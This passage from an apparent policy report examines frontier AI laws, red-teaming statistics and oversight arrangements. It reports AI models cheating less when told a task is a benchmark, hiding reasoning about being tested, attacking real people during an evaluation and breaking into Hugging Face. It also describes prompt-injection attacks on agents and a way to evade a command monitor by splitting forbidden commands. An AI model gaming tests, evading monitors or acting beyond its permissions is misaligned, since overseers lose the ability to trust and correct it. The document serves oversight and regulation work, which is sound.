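The three states use the same basic template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets risk thresholds, applies mitigations, uses third parties and handles incidents. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 was the first of these laws, and its narrow definition of an incident left out the Hugging Face break-in.

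New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a stronger version in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, then signed the amended text in March 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), does not include the ban on releasing such models.

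New York's law also adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, replacing the wider definition in the legislature's earlier bill. New York would therefore have had the same trouble as California in requiring a report of the break-in.

New York's RAISE Act improves on California's deadline for reporting incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. The 72 hours can begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that may consider additional reporting requirements. That office could perhaps ask for reports of near misses without the legislature changing the definition of an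 incident.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest, requiring every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

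The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. That is true only in a limited sense, because the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. An auditor can discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised, but the law doesn't require the auditor to attack a model or judge whether the promised test was any good. New York requires less than this. Its legislature had passed a similar audit duty, but it was dropped during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

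### Federal policy and technical standards

In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave AI red-teaming a legal definition, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It said that dedicated teams usually do this with adversarial methods, and that the flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and potential for misuse. The order also directed the government to make developers of the most powerful models report their red-team results, but didn't require any particular test. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. NIST's reference work on adversarial machine learning still uses a similar definition, but doesn't require developers to report results.

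NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the "map" function, an organisation describes a system's context and possible harms, which covers much of what a threat model does. NIST AI 600-1, the companion guide that researchers found partly unusable in the 2024 exercise, recommends red-teaming generative AI. It suggests using teams of experts, members of the public or a mixture, and advises organisations to analyse the results further before basing decisions on them.

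International standards add little that is binding. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires a risk assessment but not red-teaming. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it, and their joint AI committee has also taken on a document devoted to red-teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7.

European standards matter more, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards for high-risk systems, including on risk management and cybersecurity. These standards are late, and the Digital Omnibus gives the delay as one reason the burden on companies is heavier than expected. Until a standard defines "resilient", each provider has to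 decide what Article 15 means for its own product.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go well beyond the state laws. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme that includes attacks by expert red teams. Congress hasn't passed it. If Congress passes a suitable federal law, New York and Illinois could let developers follow federal rules instead of some or all of the state rules. Illinois would accept only a federal law that also requires independent audits.

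### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Threat model | Adversarial testing | Who tests | How much effort | Reports | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Risk assessment in no set form | Required | Provider; outsiders optional | "State of the art" | Serious incidents | Mitigate the risk |
| Code of Practice | Required, as risk scenarios | Required, among other methods | Provider and outsiders, with two exceptions | At least the state of the art | Model report; serious incidents | Corrective action if the risk is unacceptable |
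| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 (from December 2027) | Foreseeable risks and misuse | Testing required, but not expressly attacks | Provider | Enough to meet thresholds the provider sets | Serious incidents | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| SB 53 | Developer describes its approach | Not required | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Framework; risk summaries; incidents within 15 days | Whatever the framework promises |
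| RAISE (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | Not required | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | As in SB 53, but incidents within 72 hours | Whatever the framework promises |
| SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | As in SB 53 | Not required | Developer chooses; an auditor checks compliance | Developer chooses; yearly audit | As in RAISE, plus a redacted audit report | Whatever the framework promises; auditor may recommend changes |
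| NIST framework and AI 600-1 | Recommended | Recommended | Experts, the public or both | Organisation chooses | None required | Organisation chooses |

The penalties also differ widely. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, a fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU could therefore fine a company with annual revenues of $10 billion up to about $300 million, while either state could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation.

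### What a developer can do while complying

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that two employees will spend a day trying to jailbreak each new model, and that a vice-president will then "consider" what they find. The company uses outside testers only "where appropriate".

The two employees spend their day testing the model and find that it gives useful help with planning a cyberattack. The vice-president considers this for an hour and approves the release. In all three states, the company has probably kept its promise. It must publish a summary of its risk assessment, but it can redact details that would endanger public safety or reveal trade secrets. It doesn't have to file an incident report, because finding a dangerous ability in a test isn't a critical safety incident. In Illinois, an auditor would confirm that the employees had done the day of testing.

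All three laws forbid the company from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A framework this thin would also embarrass a company that wanted to sell to banks or governments, and competitors and journalists can read it. But publicity puts the most pressure on companies with reputations to protect, and few customers will read a framework closely enough to notice that "where appropriate" could mean "never".

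New York law makes this worse, because a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. A company that promises 1,000 hours of red-teaming and does 900 is therefore at greater legal risk than one that promises eight hours and does eight, and its lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise less.

The EU leaves companies less room for minimal testing. One day of work by two people would be hard to defend as state-of-the-art testing of a frontier model, and the Code would also require scenarios and, normally, outside evaluators. But the company could offer evaluators a low fee and two weeks' notice, then report that none had accepted. The AI Office would decide whether this counted as reasonable efforts, and it would have to ask what the company had offered.

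A developer that follows the Code also has to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and defend them to the AI Office. Two developers could therefore get the same red-team results and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rules.

### The AI Office's first four months

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

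The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies and was about copyright and training data. The other covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

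Asking about external evaluations was a sensible start, because the Code's exceptions depend on facts that only the developer knows. The requests also required real work from companies. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests.

By mid-October the Office was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins by their models, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these break-ins. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, which supports the Office's case. But its duties fall on providers, and the Act defines a provider largely by what it puts on the market, so a company could argue that it owes no such duties for a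 model it was still testing. If that argument succeeded, the EU law would have a gap similar to California's, though its fines are much larger.

If the Act does apply, the Code's reporting rules would suit such an event better than SB 53's. They cover serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, even if nobody is injured, and require a first report within five days.

The Office also depends on people telling it about problems. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels. Insiders can report anonymously, and companies that build products on another company's model can complain about that company. The third channel is a general complaints tool, which doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. An independent researcher who found a serious jailbreak and suspected the developer had never tested for it would have no obvious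 formal channel. That seems a mistake, since outside researchers are among the most likely to notice such problems.

The Office seems to have spent these months asking questions rather than imposing penalties. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

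### Precise requirements or open methods?

Supporters of precise rules can point to the two employees and their day of testing. Without a minimum, "adversarial testing" can mean anything from a few hours of typing to months of work by specialists, and a developer under pressure to release has a reason to do less. Auditors also need a standard to measure against. Illinois tells them to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but there are few established standards for auditing frontier AI. Regulators in other sectors, such as banking, have written much more detailed testing rules.

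The main argument for leaving methods open is that attacks change faster than legal requirements take effect. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its robustness duty for hiring tools will apply only from December 2027. A list of required attacks written into the original text would have been more than three years old before anyone had to use it. It would probably have focused on getting chatbots to say forbidden things, and might well have left out teams of agents that escape from a test and fake their logs. Developers can also train a model to pass a test they know in advance. In Xufeng He's simulation, more firms settled just inside a precise limit than just inside a vague one.

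The delay to the high-risk rules also supports the other side. Companies complained of a heavy burden partly because the detailed standards weren't ready, so they had general duties but didn't know how to meet them. This is hardest on small companies, which can't afford lawyers to work out what "appropriate" means.

The Code requires at least the state of the art, a standard that rises as methods improve, without anyone having to amend the law. The standard's weakness is that the large developers do much of the work that defines it. If they all tested less, or stopped publishing their methods, an official would find it harder to show that any one of them had fallen short.

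The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because attack techniques change every few months but other parts of a good test stay mostly the same. A law could specify who chooses the testers, what access they get, how long they have and what they must record, and let the testers choose the attacks. It could also borrow from Article 9 and require the developer to state before testing which results would stop a release. The vice-president in the example would then have had to either delay the release or approve it in violation of the company's own published criterion.

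If the law required a fixed minimum of 500 hours of testing, many companies would do exactly 500, including some that would otherwise have done more. That drawback seems acceptable for frontier developers, which are few and rich, as long as officials can raise the minimum. The requirement would be harder to justify for a small firm selling a hiring tool.

New York's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would have the new office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, so that a company could no longer comply with a plan that commits it to almost nothing. The office would review the standards every year in light of new science, recent incidents and any gaps it had found. The bill was in committee in June 2026.

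## What can a red-team result tell a regulator?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to document their adversarial testing, so the AI Office can ask to see the results. A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that the testers didn't find one with the time and access they had. Suppose one developer's testers got their model to help plan a cyberattack, while another's spent a week on a similar model and got nowhere. The AI Office couldn't conclude from this that the second model is safer, because its testers may have been less skilled.

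More testing reduces this problem but never removes it. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare red-teaming to software testing, where even a simple program can have more possible paths than anyone could run. Any claim about the program's overall reliability is therefore a prediction from a sample. The same is true of a language model, which accepts almost any text as input.

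### What 3,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts on a model and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 5 per cent:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent**

If every red-team attempt fails, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. If the true rate were above the bound, the testers would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

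The true success rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent, which would mean 1,000 successes in a million attempts. The testers would need about three million failed attempts in a row to rule out a rate above one in a million.

Even the 0.1 per cent is optimistic, because testers tend to reword the same idea. If the 3,000 attempts are 30 ideas in 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have run only 30 independent trials. The upper bound on the share of ideas that work is then about 9.5 per cent.

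Real attackers' attempts are even less independent, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works. If someone finds a method that works half the time and posts it on a forum, many of the next million attempts will use it, and the success rate that testers measured beforehand won't predict how many succeed.

For this kind of threat, the time skilled testers need to find a reusable method is probably a better measure. The red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has recorded how long it took to find a "universal jailbreak". According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government press release, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though every system the team tested remained vulnerable.

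### A competition to hijack AI agents

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The competition shows how much a red-team result can depend on who attacks and how often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times. Both this paper and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* report that participants hijacked every model at least once.

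The attack was indirect prompt injection, the same method as the planted payment reference in the bank example. In each of 41 scenarios, an AI agent had an ordinary task and the attacker controlled one piece of text the agent would read. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker must write a marketing email that makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. The organisers hid the models' names, so participants couldn't single out a company they disliked.

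Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13 of them.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the figures for Opus still illustrate what small tests can miss. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it and succeeded roughly 60 times. If attempts were independent, a small team making only 100 attempts would have had a 61 per cent chance of finding nothing. The evidence is also thin for the 24 scenarios where nobody beat Opus. With an average of about 320 attempts per scenario, zero successes is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.9 per cent.

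The attempts weren't independent. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models. The largest family presented the situation to the agent as a simulation with a control panel, and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five families each came from a single participant. A red team without one of these people could have given the same models a much better report.

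A red-team result also depends on which attacks were used. When the researchers reused successful attacks against other models, those that had beaten Opus worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the target, but none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. So a developer that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will probably get a clean result, which is very little evidence that the model is secure.

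### Comparing success rates

CAISI argues that competitions like this can help users compare the risks of different models. That is reasonable when attackers target the models under the same rules, but regulators will mostly see separate reports from separate companies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often fail because the attack success rates measure different things. Medical researchers wouldn't compare one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year survival rate.

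To make attack success rates comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to specify a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks cover, and the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. The rates also depend on how testers combine repeated tries. If a harmful request succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a team that counts each try separately will report 1 per cent, while a team that counts a success whenever any of 50 tries works will report about 39 per cent for the same model.

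The competition's average success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. Successes made up 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use all attempts, which seems right, but another organiser could use submissions and make every model look about four times worse.

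Newer figures from the same company are hard to compare with the old ones. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in Gray Swan's latest prompt-injection tests, the probability of compromise "across 15 different attacks" was 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent for an Nvidia model. If that means the chance that at least one of 15 attacks works, the comparable figure for Opus 4.5 would be about 7 per cent, assuming the attacks succeed independently, and Gemini 4 Argon looks considerably safer. If it is an average over single attacks, the comparable figure is 0.5 per cent, and Gemini 4 Argon looks considerably less safe.

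Attack effort and model settings can differ even within one competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts, many more than Opus. It also ran with step-by-step reasoning on, while Opus ran with it off. Neither difference seems to explain the ranking. Most models faced a similar number of attackers, and the one model the researchers tested both ways resisted slightly better with reasoning on.

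The absolute rates are harder to interpret. The attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages few real attackers would have. But they had only one turn, while a real attacker might adapt to the agent's replies. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Reading 270,000 responses by hand is impractical, so testers often have another language model judge them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels and found that the judges were poor at telling harmful answers from harmless ones when the answers came from attacks. Attacks can produce distorted answers, so a judge that does well on ordinary harmful text may fail on them. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's robustness depends heavily on the model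 used and the wording of its instructions, and that attackers can manipulate the judge.

Small error rates in the judge matter a lot when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 attacks succeed, and the judge correctly flags 45 of them but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the failures. The measured total will be 244 successes, nearly five times the true number. If the developer then fixes the weakness completely, the measured success rate will fall only from 2.4 to 2 per cent, because the judge will still wrongly flag 200 failed attacks.

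The competition avoided part of this problem by having a program check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as marking the email as read. This doesn't work for harmful advice, because the danger is in the content of the answer. For those cases, people should at least regrade a random sample of answers, including some that the judge passed as harmless.

A correct verdict on an answer doesn't show that the answer would help anyone do harm. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise the missing comparison with ordinary tools. They also complain that exercises usually end as soon as harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a person could use it. And they object to researchers treating "no significant difference" between people with and without AI as reassurance. They want researchers to decide beforehand how large an effect would be worrying and then show that the true effect is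 smaller, which usually takes far more participants.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, clean test results will be misleading. Unlike the problem of a small sample, this can't be fixed by adding more runs of the same tests.

On 2 December, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

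A model that considers whether it is being tested may still decide that the situation is real, or behave the same either way, so the 96 per cent is not the share of results that a regulator should throw out. A more relevant number is 43 per cent, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. That is the share of automated audit transcripts in which Anthropic, by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

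A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they could cheat, and in some runs added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

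Red-team tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself instead of the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on the purpose a model infers for the test. For instance, a model that treats an exercise as a hacking contest might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

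Testers can't rely on a model's output to show that it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 per cent of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. This is a good reason to let testers examine a model's internal activity, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls for.

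Bad behaviour in a test is strong evidence even when the model believes the scenario is simulated. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the incident and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence whatever the model believed.

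Good behaviour in a red-team test deserves less weight unless the testers can show that the model's awareness of being tested made little difference. They could show this by running the same task with and without cues that it is a test, as peralice did, and reporting both results.

### The charge of security theatre

Soon after Biden's executive order gave AI red-teaming a legal definition, Michael Feffer and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that exercises under that name differed in their purpose, what the testers attacked, the resources they had and what happened to the results. They thought red-teaming could be valuable, but that offering it as an answer to every risk came close to security theatre, which means visible precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

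Spelda and Stritecky took the criticism further a year later. They argue that companies present alternating rounds of training and red-teaming as a source of safety, although no number of rounds can guarantee it. They believe that the methods are good for developing products but can't support the assurances policymakers want, and that companies use them partly to manage public unease.

Red-teaming can't guarantee safety, but that is a very high standard. Medical regulators approve drugs based on trials that can miss rare side effects. They can do this because trial reports include enough detail for them to judge what the trials might have missed. Chouldechova and colleagues also draw on medical trials, and treat the weakness of red-team statistics as a measurement problem that better practice can reduce.

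There is also some evidence that imperfect tests are informative. OpenAI found that models that scored better on its test of whether they respect warnings also tended to behave better in real use, even though the test conditions differed from real use. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and ranking models correctly doesn't show that the best one is safe enough. Still, the finding is evidence against the view that such tests are only for show. That criticism applies best to a developer that announces it has red-teamed its model but discloses nothing about how.

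### What a report must contain

Before relying on a red-team result, a regulator needs to know who the testers were imitating, what they had access to, how hard they tried, what they counted as success, and what the developer did about the findings. The invented examples below show how a report on a model's cyberattack safeguards could cover these points badly or well.

| Item | Too vague to use | Usable |
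|---|---|---|
| Adversary | "Malicious users" | A criminal with basic programming skills, a month and $5,000 |
| Access | "Full access to the model" | The release version, first with its filters on and then off; testers could read its reasoning |
| Effort | "Extensive testing" | Six specialists, 400 hours, 3,000 attempts using 45 distinct methods |
| Success criterion | "Harmful output" | An attack plan that two security experts judged workable; the automated judge agreed with them on 280 of 300 sampled answers |
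| Fixes and retests | "We addressed all findings" | Nine methods worked; engineers blocked seven; new testers then made 1,000 attempts and succeeded twice |

AISI's account of its Zero Energy test is a good real example of this kind of detail. In the test, AI models attacked a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. A regulator who read only that sentence might conclude that AI can now break into any company.

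But AISI also disclosed that the models' safeguards were off, that no security staff were responding, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The stronger model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and AISI noted that a bigger budget or human help might improve the results. With these details, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments while warning that the test didn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

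Retests need as much detail as the original test. When the bank's testers sent 200 payments with planted instructions, six worked. If the engineers improve the filter and the testers resend those six without success, this shows only that the filter now blocks those six messages. If the testers instead write 200 new ones and all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1.5 per cent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who spends a pound on 100 one-penny payments would still have a 78 per cent chance that at least one works. The bank may well have fixed the problem, but it would need a much larger retest to show it.

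The report also has to identify the exact version of the model, because later changes can undo a fix. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to break a model's safety training, and even harmless examples weakened it. If anyone can download and retrain a model, a red-team report on the version the developer released may not describe the version people are using.

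## How do findings reach the people who decide?

The people who first read a red-team report usually can't delay a release or amend a rule. The finding has to go through several people before it reaches someone who can, so even a report with every detail a regulator needs may have no effect.

### One finding from start to finish

Suppose a tester at a large AI developer discovers a flaw in the monitor that watches the company's coding agents for forbidden commands. If an agent splits a forbidden command into four harmless-looking ones, the monitor usually misses it. Eight things should then happen:

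1. *Discovery.* The tester records the method, the version of the monitor and the result, which is 45 misses in 50 attempts.
2. *Severity rating.* An engineer rates the flaw "low" because the agents have no internet access. A colleague then shows that they can get online through a tool for downloading software, and the rating rises to "high".
3. *Owner.* The monitoring team wants the model's trainers to fix the flaw, and the trainers want the monitoring team to do it. A manager gives one of them the job and a deadline.
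4. *Retest.* New testers try other ways of splitting commands as well as the original one.
5. *Risk assessment.* The analysts had assumed that the monitor catches 99 per cent of forbidden commands. They replace that figure and recalculate.
6. *Release decision.* An executive compares the new estimate with the company's stated tolerance and delays the next model if the risk is too high.
7. *Outside report.* The company tells a regulator or assessor what it found and what it did.
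8. *Revision of the rule.* The company's policy required the monitor to check "every command". Its authors extend it to sequences of commands, and a standards body considers the same change.

Companies have their own reason to finish the first four steps, since an unfixed flaw could hurt them. The last four steps can delay a product or invite scrutiny, so findings probably stall there more often.

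In summer 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

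A finding can also stall because someone underrates its severity. In July 2025 the US government's testers at CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the testers then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. If the testers had accepted their first rating, OpenAI would have had little reason to fix the vulnerabilities quickly. Adding a second tester with different skills is a cheap way to guard against this kind of mistake.

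### Red-teamers who had to let the defenders win

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Eleven described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. By then, acting on a finding about the product's basic design requires expensive rework and delays the launch.

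One interviewee's red team got into the back end of weather-forecasting software and paused the sensors linked to the AI system, and the defending team had no means of fixing the flaw. Managers initially liked some of the red team's work because they thought its fake disaster reports might attract attention on social media, but they later angrily ordered the testers to stop. Another interviewee's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

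Red-teamers were often badly placed to resist. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another organisation's red team consisted of four part-time interns, who probably could not have stopped a launch.

Regulation sometimes narrowed what red teams looked for. A tester of a government chatbot worked from a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, writing prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company didn't want to be the least compliant firm in AI safety but was happy to be the second least, since regulators would probably go after the worst. A company with that aim has no use for findings beyond the regulator's list, and its red team will soon stop looking for them.

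An outside requirement can also help a finding get decision-makers' attention. A tester of an app for trying on clothes and make-up said that early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which put a lot of pressure on the company behind the app. Apple, unlike the red team, could keep the app out of the store.

The interviews are good evidence of how organisations block findings, but they can't show how often it happens. Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants, more than half had under a year's experience, and most of the products were far from the frontier. China's content rules also make word lists unusually important there, though pressure to launch on time isn't unique to China.

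### Who defines the harm

A finding's severity rating depends on what the organisation counts as harm. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, examines this question through 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. Organisers of such events typically give a group of people access to a system, invite them to elicit undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results. Someone has to decide beforehand which behaviour is undesirable, and the participants seldom have much say.

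Singh and colleagues object that the public can test finished systems but can't shape them during development. They want evaluators to start from people's everyday experience of harm, and to examine a model's answers, the organisation that builds it and the society that uses it. They also see public events as a way to teach people how AI fails.

One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on AI for schools, tested for misleading answers that he called "not good" rather than harmful. If the company's form had boxes only for weapons, hate speech and privacy, a confident wrong answer to a ten-year-old wouldn't fit any of them, so nobody would rate it or have to fix it. Teachers and parents could have pointed this out before the company designed the form.

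Public participation would do less for a flaw in an internal monitor, which only people with access to the company's systems can find.

### Outsiders inside the companies

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. If managers set aside a finding, an outsider who has seen the records can tell the public, as long as the contract allows it.

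Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover.

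Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report, is in that tier.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that bank examiners work for the state, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

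METR had already tested how redactions work in a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and it listed important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. The evaluators were also free to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published its conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

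OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

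Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, and states that this isn't comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside the company. The full findings, including those results, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release, so reporting to it is the most promising way in any of these arrangements for an outsider's finding to hold up a release.

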